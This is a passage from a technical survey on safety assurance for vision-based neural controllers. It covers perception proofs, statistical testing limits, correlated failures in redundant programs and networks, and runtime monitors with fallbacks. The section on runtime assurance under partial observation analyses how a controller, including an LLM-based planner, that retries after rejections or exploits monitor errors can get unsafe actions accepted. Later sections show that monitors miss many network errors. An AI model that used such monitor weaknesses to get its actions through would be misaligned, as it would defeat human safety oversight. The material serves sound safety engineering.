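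1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Even at the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, this comes to 96 percent over 30 steps, so it guarantees very little. Scarbro and colleagues leave a similar proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that they calibrated the network on images from random positions, but the shield affects where the robot goes and therefore which images it sees. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in use, recalibrating and repeating, but haven't yet investigated whether this works. Geng and colleagues avoid the mismatch by recording runs with the final controller, but would need new runs if they changed it.

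### Deriving the images from geometry

Some researchers avoid sampling by describing how the image depends on the machine's state. Estornell and colleagues do this for simple simulated scenes, such as a cart balancing a pole. They split the image into parts and describe how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes. For a range of states, they bound every pixel's value between linear functions, then carry those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

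The resulting sets contain every state the simulated system can reach. With colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the image took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for the cart and pole, and 26 for a two-part swinging arm. The sets were useful for several steps but widened over time, especially for the outer part of the arm. The proof covers drawn images, and Estornell and colleagues accept that real-world use would need further guarantees.

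Santa Cruz and colleagues prove a limit on a network's error in estimating a camera's position and orientation from an image of a real, flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or runway marking. They use geometry and the camera's focal length and resolution to calculate the ideal black-and-white image of the object from any position, then use these images to train the network and prove the limit. The limit holds if the whole object is visible, clearly different camera positions give different images, and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. Tests with a real camera and a traffic sign agreed with the limit.

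This answers the critics better than a larger sample would, because the limit comes from optics and would apply even at an airport nobody has photographed. But fog, glare and mud add pixel noise, so statistical evidence is still needed to show how often the noise in real images stays within the permitted amount. Santa Cruz and colleagues also object that statistical guarantees don't combine. That seems too strong, since the union bound combines them whenever they apply to the same mix of inputs.

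### Learned models of what the camera sees

Most road scenes contain more than flat signs, so researchers train another network to stand in for the camera, then verify the controller against every image this surrogate can produce. Earlier surrogates varied the images with random noise. The noise had no physical meaning, so nobody could tell which lighting or weather a proof covered.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities as the surrogate's inputs instead. For emergency braking, these are the distance to an obstacle and the height of the sun. The verifier covers every sun height from 0 to 90 degrees at every step, so the proof doesn't assume that errors in successive pictures are independent.

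They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove that the car stops in time from each:

| Surrogate and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale surrogate, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale surrogate, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour surrogate, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

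The crashes are weak evidence about perception, because the car couldn't stop in time from about 32 percent of the starting conditions even with perfect vision and full braking. Its maximum deceleration is 7.93 metres per second squared.

The colour surrogate scored 0.82 against frames it hadn't seen on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier surrogate scored 0.49. All the frames were 32-by-32-pixel images of a single town in a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that was easier to verify. The replacement's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a network of the original design.

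They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to a real camera. To provide one, engineers would have to show that every real image differs from some generated image by at most a bounded amount. That is the original problem again, except that the error to be bounded is now in thousands of pixels instead of one distance.

All these studies contain a proof, but none of the proofs covers the whole path from the world to the machine's behaviour:

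| Study | What the proof covers | What has to be true as well |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | The machine's motion for all errors within the limits | New runs resemble the recorded ones, and even then 5 percent may exceed the limits |
| Scarbro and colleagues | A shielded robot with perfect perception | The network's set contains the true state |
| Estornell and colleagues | All images that a simulated scene can produce | Real images match the simulated ones |
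| Santa Cruz and colleagues | All images of a known sign within the noise limit | Real images stay within the noise limit |
| Akinwande and colleagues | All images that the surrogate can generate | The surrogate matches the camera |

### What happens when conditions change

Measurements support the critics' main point. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports tests of image classifiers on pictures with added noise, after calibration on clean ones. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, but they did so only 87 percent of the time with mild noise and 50 percent with the strongest noise.

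Changes in weather and lighting can also make an error bound fail. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports average coverage in fog of about 40 to 97 percent, depending on the method and the test setting. The runway alignment network that Paul and colleagues studied did much worse at night, so an error bound based on daytime images would probably fail after dark.

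Several methods adjust for such changes, but each needs an assumption of its own:

- Engineers can state in advance how large the change may be and widen the limit to match. In the noise tests this kept coverage higher, but strong noise exceeded the stated amount, and allowing for more would have made the prediction sets larger.
- They can use unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, with the network's own answers as provisional labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a minimum coverage for this approach, provided that the appearance of each class changes by a limited amount. It reduced the loss of coverage on standard image sets, again with larger prediction sets.
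- They can assume that new conditions are an unknown mixture of known ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this with 26 known domains. Standard conformal prediction missed its target in some mixtures, while the adaptive methods met it in all of them. Calibrating for the worst domain also worked but was far too cautious.

These assumptions are weaker than exchangeability, and an engineer with pictures from the new conditions can partly check them. But none of the assumptions covers a condition that nobody has imagined. For example, a mixture of the 26 domains can't contain snow if none of the domains does.

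### Evidence that would settle the question

For a particular operational domain, the two sides could agree on a test, but they would first have to decide what counts as one case. A case is a flight if the claim is about more flights at airports already in the data, but an airport if the claim is about new airports, however many pictures each one supplies. The test specification for the runway sign network includes three airports. Even if a fourth airport were similar in kind to those three, it would have a 1 in 4 chance of producing a larger error than any of them. Reducing that chance to 5 percent for the next airport would take 19 airports in the test, and reducing it to 1 percent would take 99.

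The developer would then record complete runs with the final camera and controller, and measure the true position independently, for example with a surveyed track. Each important condition, such as night or haze, would need at least 99 runs of its own for a 1 percent allowance per run. The developer would have to set the final limits before anyone looked at results from the airports and weather kept back for the test.

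Suppose the error is allowed to exceed the limit in 1 percent of runs, and it does so in 10 of 1,000 new runs. The critics would then have little reason to reject that limit for that domain, though they could still reject it for another. If the error exceeded the limit in 40 runs, chance would be a poor explanation. No such test could support a claim about all roads in all weather, because nobody can draw a representative sample from a domain without a boundary.

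The developer can still use the result of a failed test. In the taxiway loop, the controller can tolerate an error of 1 metre, so if haze raises the measured error bound from 0.6 to 0.9 metres, the proof still holds with the new figure. If haze raises it to 1.3 metres, the developer has to improve the network, change the controller or keep the aircraft out of haze.

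## Can very low failure rates be shown, or built from redundant parts?

A few hundred runs are enough to check whether a component exceeds its error limit in 1 percent of them. Catastrophic failures on an airliner are allowed at most once in a billion flight hours, and testing can't establish a rate that low. Some engineers therefore hope to reach it by combining parts that each fail far more often but seldom at the same time, and multiplying their failure probabilities. Sceptics reply that redundant programs or neural networks tend to fail on the same inputs as each other, and that checking for this takes about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

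### The limit on testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that:

λ ≤ 3/T

| Rate to show, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
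| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to 4.7 billion hours. The 95 percent describes the test rather than the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of finishing the test without a failure.

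In 1993, Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a computer allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Testers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. If the trends held, testers would have to remove 9 to 58 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

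Testing faster than real time works better for systems that seldom act. A system that receives one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controllers handle about ten inputs a second or more, and the runway sign network receives about ten pictures a second. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer with no prior opinion should expect from a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated the probability that it lasts another t hours as:

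t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. A developer's past successes add little confidence. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own.

Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They don't conclude that the target is too strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

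### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before its final tests. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the least favourable interpretation of this knowledge with the test results. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to neural networks.

Suppose engineers want 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They start with some confidence that it is ten times lower, at 10⁻¹⁰, and claim nothing else:

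| Initial confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ | Hours without a failure still needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | None |

For targets this low, the result depends almost entirely on the initial belief, as Littlewood and Strigini warned, so the method mainly shows how much the engineers are assuming. It is more useful for moderate targets, such as the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, where a realistic test can change the result.

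An expert's remaining doubt can also matter more than the failure rate they claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating such confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the claim sets no limit on the failure rate. In the worst case the system would then fail on every use, so the overall probability of failure could be just over 1 percent.

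The method is more useful for predicting failure over a limited period. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that a short conventional program has no faults. If it runs for any period without failing, the probability that it fails during another period of the same length is at most 2.6 percent, compared with 50 percent under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior opinion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which developers expand use in stages as the evidence grows. But few engineers would claim a 90 percent chance that a perception network has no faults.

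The method requires unchanged software as well as unchanged operating conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, but only tests of the same software version count. With newer methods, engineers can reuse evidence from before an update if they can argue that the update was an improvement. This is hard to argue for a retrained network, because retraining may have introduced new errors. Most versions of the method also assume independent tests, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) derives conservative bounds without that assumption.

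### What car fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the testing limit to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

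Driverless taxis have now covered almost the first of those distances. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for unreported crashes. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences:

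| Crashes involving | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Three crashes is a small number, but the gap between 3 and the 58 expected from human drivers is far too large to be explained by chance. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

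Waymo acknowledges that there isn't yet enough data to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate from *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is harder to test. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's fleet has driven about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the EU's limit.

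Waymo's comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN and British rules refer to careful ones. Waymo has considered comparing its taxis with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo's record also combines many software versions and comes from cities with little snow.

It is strong evidence that these taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. But it doesn't give a failure rate for the perception network, because crash statistics don't include cases where the network missed a pedestrian who then got out of the way.

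### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a car has two separate sensing channels, and each misses an obstacle once in 10,000 uses. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million uses

Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as thick fog. The joint probability becomes about:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶, or once in a million uses

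The shared 1 percent makes joint misses a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. It also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. If each channel misses a tenth as often but still shares 1 percent of its misses, the joint rate falls tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Mobileye makes the best-known case for multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems. It builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and laser scanners. Each creates its own complete picture of the surroundings, whereas many other designs merge all the sensor data into one. If each system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the errors are independent, both should do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Developers could check each system's rate with about 30,000 hours of driving, instead of the 300 million needed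 to check the combined rate directly.

Mobileye allows for some dependence between sensors by letting the joint error rate be c times the product of their separate error rates. It argues that c should be small because the sensors fail for different physical reasons. Metal objects may cause radar errors without affecting a camera. In fog, a camera can miss real objects, while a laser scanner may report objects that aren't there.

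This is a good reason to expect fewer shared errors than two cameras would have, but it doesn't give a value for c. In the fog example c is 100, and it would be 10,000 if the channels always failed together. Tests of each system alone can't tell these cases apart. ASIL decomposition avoids the multiplication but still requires independence.

Butler and Finelli illustrate how a long test can mislead. In their example, three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed the programs failed independently, they would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate was about 10⁻⁷.

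### The experiment with 27 programs

N-version programming runs several programs that different teams have written from the same specification and decides the output by vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

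Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities still sometimes failed on the same cases. On average, programs from the University of Virginia failed on 433 cases in a million, and those from the University of California at Irvine failed on 837. In pairs with one program from each university, both programs failed on an average of 11 cases in a million. If their failures were independent, the average would be about 0.4. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of roughly 40 compared with the average Virginia program, rather than the factor of about 1,200 expected under independence.

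Individual pairs of programs varied widely around these averages. One program failed in 323 cases, and a program from the other university failed in all of them. Other pairs never failed together.

Some mistakes were natural for different people to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

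One can object that the programmers were students and that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. They conclude that N-version programming may be much less reliable than independent failures would imply, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments confirmed the result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

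### Why difficult inputs cause shared errors

Two programs can fail together even if their developers never copy each other or make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably difficult and the other is more likely to fail too.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed program fails on input x. The probability that two separately developed programs both fail is then:

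(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term, so it is correct only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and a program fails on 1 percent of those and on none of the others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Two such programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, the same rate as for the two channels that share 1 percent of their misses.

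The same reasoning applies to networks, which may also share training data, designs and labelling mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks with different designs made remarkably similar errors, while the overlap between the errors of networks and people was little more than chance would produce. This suggests that an attentive pilot may be a better second channel than another network, though people have weaknesses of their own.

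Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were text tasks, so the 60 percent figure can't be used in an error budget for cameras. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors will be more independent in better networks.

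Language models have made N-version programming more practical by removing much of the cost of writing many versions of a program, which had limited its use. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. However, versions written by one model may share that model's errors.

### Successive pictures are not separate channels

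A network's misses tend to come together when pictures are similar, so taking several pictures also provides less redundancy than it appears to. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this kind of dependence using the overall probability of failure, X, and the probability of failing again immediately after a failure, Λ. If the results are independent, Λ equals X.

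Suppose the sign network misses 10 percent of pictures, but after a miss it has a 90 percent chance of missing the next one. Misses then come in runs averaging ten pictures. The rule that requires 6 detections in 12 pictures would miss about 8 percent of signs, compared with 0.005 percent if the errors were independent.

These runs also reduce how much engineers learn from a test. The correlation between neighbouring results is:

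ρ = (Λ − X) / (1 − X) = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89

In a long recording, n consecutive pictures measure the miss rate roughly as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, which here is about one independent picture for every 17 recorded. A test with 26,393 consecutive pictures would therefore be equivalent to only about 1,550 independent ones. Waiting longer between pictures could reduce the correlation, but an approaching aircraft leaves little time to wait, and low sun may affect the whole approach.

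### Data that would justify multiplication

Engineers can measure joint errors by running both channels on the same encounters and separately establishing what was there. They need the separate check because the channels' own records won't show a pedestrian that both missed. For a car, developers could check against later images, taken when the pedestrian was closer and easier to see.

The number of encounters depends on the joint rate that the developers want to show. With no joint misses, 95 percent confidence requires:

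| Claim | Independent encounters |
|---|---|
| One channel misses at most once in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Both miss at most once in a million | 3 million |
| Both miss at most once in 100 million | 300 million |

A large fleet could collect 3 million encounters, so redundancy can support fairly low failure rates as well as moderate ones. The last row shows why testing each channel separately is attractive and how much test evidence the independence assumption has to replace.

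Developers can make better use of their data by measuring each condition separately. If each channel misses 1 percent of obstacles in fog, and those misses are independent, both channels should miss together in about one foggy encounter in 10,000. Developers could test that prediction by seeking out tens of thousands of foggy encounters, then weight the result by how often fog occurs. They would still need to set an upper limit on the rate of joint misses in clear weather, which could take millions of encounters because misses are so rare there.

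Using these measurements to change the design is likely to help more than adding another similar network. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. If most joint misses occur in fog, for example, a radar that works well in fog could help more than a third camera. The developers would then have to measure the joint rate again. If they recorded 3 million independent encounters without a joint miss, they could enter one in a million in the error budget, even if multiplying the separate rates gave one in 100 million.

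## Do monitors and fallbacks work when their own inputs are wrong?

If the monitor and fallback in a simplex architecture keep the machine safe whatever the network commands, nobody has to measure how often the network is wrong. But the monitor needs an estimate of the machine's state. In the braking example, a sensor error of 2 metres moved the switching point by only 2 metres, but if glare hides the obstacle completely, the monitor has no distance to check.

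Supporters of containment treat state estimation as ordinary engineering that uses sensors with known error limits. Critics reply that the estimate may come from the same camera the network uses, or from another network. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes an aircraft landing near ground vehicles. The monitor receives only the vehicles' apparent positions, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

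### A guarantee that holds for any controller

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when a safety case can ignore the controller. The paper defines a guarantee as independent of the controller if the same limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome holds for every possible controller, including one that knows the true state and exploits the monitor's mistakes.

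Engineers commonly certify a monitor by showing that it accepts any one unsafe action at most, say, 5 percent of the time. The overall chance of accepting an unsafe action can still be higher, because many modern controllers, such as planners built on language models, propose another action after a rejection, and each proposal is another chance for the monitor to be wrong.

The paper's smallest example is abstract, but it could describe a drone choosing among ten landing sites:

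1. An obstacle reaches x metres into each site, and a site is unsafe if x is zero or more.
2. The monitor measures each x with an independent Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. It accepts a site if the measurement is below a threshold c.
3. All ten sites are unsafe by the same margin Δ, and engineers choose c so that the monitor accepts each with a probability of 5 percent.
4. The drone proposes one site after another and lands at the first one the monitor accepts.

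The probability of landing at an unsafe site is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 50 sites it is 92 percent.

The example has a flaw. If Δ is 1 metre, c must be −0.64, and the monitor would accept a site with x = 0 about 26 percent of the time. Such a site is also unsafe, so the monitor does not have the 5 percent error rate that the example assumes. Setting Δ to zero fixes this. The threshold becomes −1.64, the monitor accepts each unsafe site at most 5 percent of the time, and the chance of accepting at least one of ten borderline sites is again 40 percent. The argument therefore works, but mainly for borderline actions, because with the corrected threshold the chance is only about 4 percent for ten sites that are unsafe by a metre.

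The result also depends on errors being independent, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. If one calibration fault shifted all ten measurements equally, the probability would stay at 5 percent despite the retries. In the worst case, where the monitor never errs on two sites at once, the probability would be 50 percent. A classic simplex monitor judges one command per cycle, so this problem doesn't arise within a cycle.

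To restore the guarantee, the monitor has to control the probability that its whole set of permitted actions contains any unsafe one. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the worst that any controller can achieve in a single decision. For a whole run, they need several conditions:

- The monitor calculates a set of possible states that contains the true one throughout the run, except with probability Γ.
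- It permits only actions that are safe in every state in that set and leave the fallback able to recover.
- The network has no other route to the motors, and can't relax the check by reporting high confidence.
- A proof shows that the fallback works if all earlier decisions were sound, except with probability η.

If the check involves no randomness, the probability of an unsafe outcome during the run is at most Γ + η, whatever the controller does. For example, if Γ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 10⁻⁵, this probability is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

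This supports containment, but Γ must also hold for every controller. A physical limit on radar noise could meet that condition, but a conformal limit calibrated on runs with one controller doesn't. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the conformal limit whenever they retrain the controller.

### Situations that look the same to the monitor

Some errors are beyond any monitor. Suppose the road ahead is either empty or contains a pedestrian hidden by glare, and the sensor readings are the same in both cases. Continuing at full speed is safe only on the empty road. Wan and colleagues prove that:

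P(permit when unsafe) + P(refuse when safe) + δ ≥ 1

Here δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The monitor's decision depends only on the readings, so its probability of permitting the action can differ by at most δ between the two situations. If δ is 0 and the monitor may permit full speed in at most 1 percent of cases with a hidden pedestrian, it must refuse full speed in at least 99 percent of cases with an empty road and the same glare. If δ is 0.3, it must still refuse in at least 69 percent.

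Better software can't overcome this limit, but the machine can still be safe. The car could slow to a speed that is safe in both situations, hand over to the fallback, or use a road where a fence keeps pedestrians out. Engineers could also add a sensor that glare doesn't affect.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs in mobile phone networks. If two sensors measure the same distance and disagree, the monitor can't determine which is wrong, but a majority vote among three sensors can overrule one wrong reading. In general, a conventional switching monitor with noise-free sensors can tolerate q corrupted measurements only if it could still determine the safety-relevant part of the state after losing any 2q measurements. If trusted sensors alone can determine that part, the monitor can tolerate any number of corrupted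 measurements from the others. Otherwise, the monitor can stay safe by assuming the worst state consistent with its data, but an attacker can then trigger the fallback at will.

### Monitors that judge the network

The monitors discussed so far compare the machine's physical state with a safe envelope. Another kind checks whether the network's input looks unfamiliar or the network's confidence or internal signals look abnormal. Such a monitor doesn't need the obstacle's position, so in principle it could flag an unreliable state estimate.

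Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested simple monitors on a network that locates runways in images. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen, and it made an error on 20.2 percent of them by a strict standard. The paper uses measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which give each result as a share of all images. Converted into detection and false-alarm rates, the results are:

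| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the aircraft is in the normal approach zone | 23% | 20% |
| Whether brightness, saturation, detail or edges are unusual | 20% | 19% |
| Whether signals inside the network are unusual | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct answers, so the first two are barely better than chance on these images. Even with all three, the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent.

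When Dario and colleagues added the heaviest fog to the images, the image-property monitor caught 96 percent of the network's errors but also rejected 94 percent of its correct answers. With the strongest noise, it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 percent of errors and rejected 22 percent of correct answers. The monitor largely detected fog and noise, which is useful if those conditions lie outside the operational domain but doesn't identify which images the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues deliberately used basic monitors, and they concluded that the false-alarm rates were too high for safety-critical systems.

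More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs can have the same weakness. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three of these could predict when an object detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. They measured how often each monitor gave a higher risk score to a photograph with a missed person than to one without. The three monitors scored between 52 and 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

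Their own monitor scored 92.9 percent. It was trained on examples of the detector's failures and compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision network. With the alarm set to reject 5 percent of the good photographs, the monitor reduced the share of people missed in accepted photographs from 35.7 to 15.5 percent. The benefit was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the same alarm setting reduced the share from 33.9 to 28.6 percent.

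Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs miss confident errors on ordinary-looking ones, because a network can be wrong about a familiar input. For example, a photograph of a person in a dark coat beside a dark hedge can have normal brightness and resemble thousands of training pictures. If the network's internal signals contain no trace of the person, its confidence in "nobody here" may be high, and a monitor that reads those signals has no information about the person either.

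Suppose 5 percent of images are unfamiliar and the network is wrong on 30 percent of those, but on only 5 percent of the familiar ones. Unfamiliar images then account for 1.5 errors per 100 images and familiar ones for 4.75. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 24 percent of the errors.

Detecting distribution shift from a batch of images is more reliable than from a single image, but slower. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that single-image methods ran within milliseconds with modest accuracy, while methods that use a window of recent images worked better once they had collected enough images. At ten images a second, a window of 100 takes ten seconds to fill, far longer than the 1.2 seconds available for detecting a runway sign. Window methods suit slow changes, such as a lens getting dirty over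 several weeks.

Statistical guarantees for these alarms may also cover less than they seem to. The robot monitor in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a proven limit on false alarms, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions. The limit doesn't cover missed failures.

### A hazard budget for the network, monitor and fallback

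Engineers can combine these figures in an approximate formula:

hazard rate ≈ r × m + c × f

Here r is the rate of dangerous network errors, m is the chance that the monitor misses one, c is how often the monitor calls the fallback, and f is the chance that the fallback fails when called.

Suppose a car's network makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. The monitor also raises nine false alarms per 100 hours, so it calls the fallback about once in ten hours. The fallback fails once in 10,000 calls. Then:

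0.01 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is one hazard per 50,000 hours, and half of the risk comes from the fallback. A more sensitive monitor could raise the total. If it missed half as many errors but raised three times as many false alarms, the hazard rate would increase to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The figure for m has to apply at the moments when the network is wrong. A monitor may miss one obstacle in 1,000 overall but many more in the glare that also confuses the network. Reliability engineers divide the failure rate of redundant hardware into an independent part and a common-cause part, as in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015). If a share β of the network's dangerous errors has a cause that also blinds the monitor, the chance of a miss becomes β + (1 − β) × 0.001:

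| Share of errors that also blind the monitor | Chance of a miss | One hazard in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50,000 hours |
| 1% | 1.1% | 8,300 hours |
| 10% | 10.1% | 980 hours |
| All | 100% | 100 hours |

The conditions that cause the network and monitor to fail can also cause the fallback to fail. Heavy rain may cause network errors, hide an obstacle from the monitor and lengthen the braking distance, which would raise r, m and f together.

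The general safety standard IEC 61508, like ASIL decomposition, lets engineers put the whole safety requirement on the monitor if it is sufficiently independent of the learned component, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020).

Measuring the monitor's miss rate, m, takes many failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the chance of a miss by the sum of a chosen target, 1/(n + 1) for n recorded failures, and a term for how much real failures differ from the recorded ones. A bound of 0.1 percent would need at least 999 recorded failures, which would take about 100,000 hours of driving in this example. If 5 percent of real failures were of a kind not in the recordings, the bound would rise by 5 percentage points. The three runway monitors together missed 52 percent of errors, so a monitor of that quality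 would only about halve the first term.

### Simple sensors, wider margins and earlier switching

Supporters of containment have several replies. One is to give the monitor its own simple sensor. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose authors include Lui Sha, use a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that provably detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance:

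height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the scanner and algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the algorithm would detect any obstacle at least 0.6 metres high from 40 metres away. Engineers can then calculate the highest speed from which the car can always stop in time.

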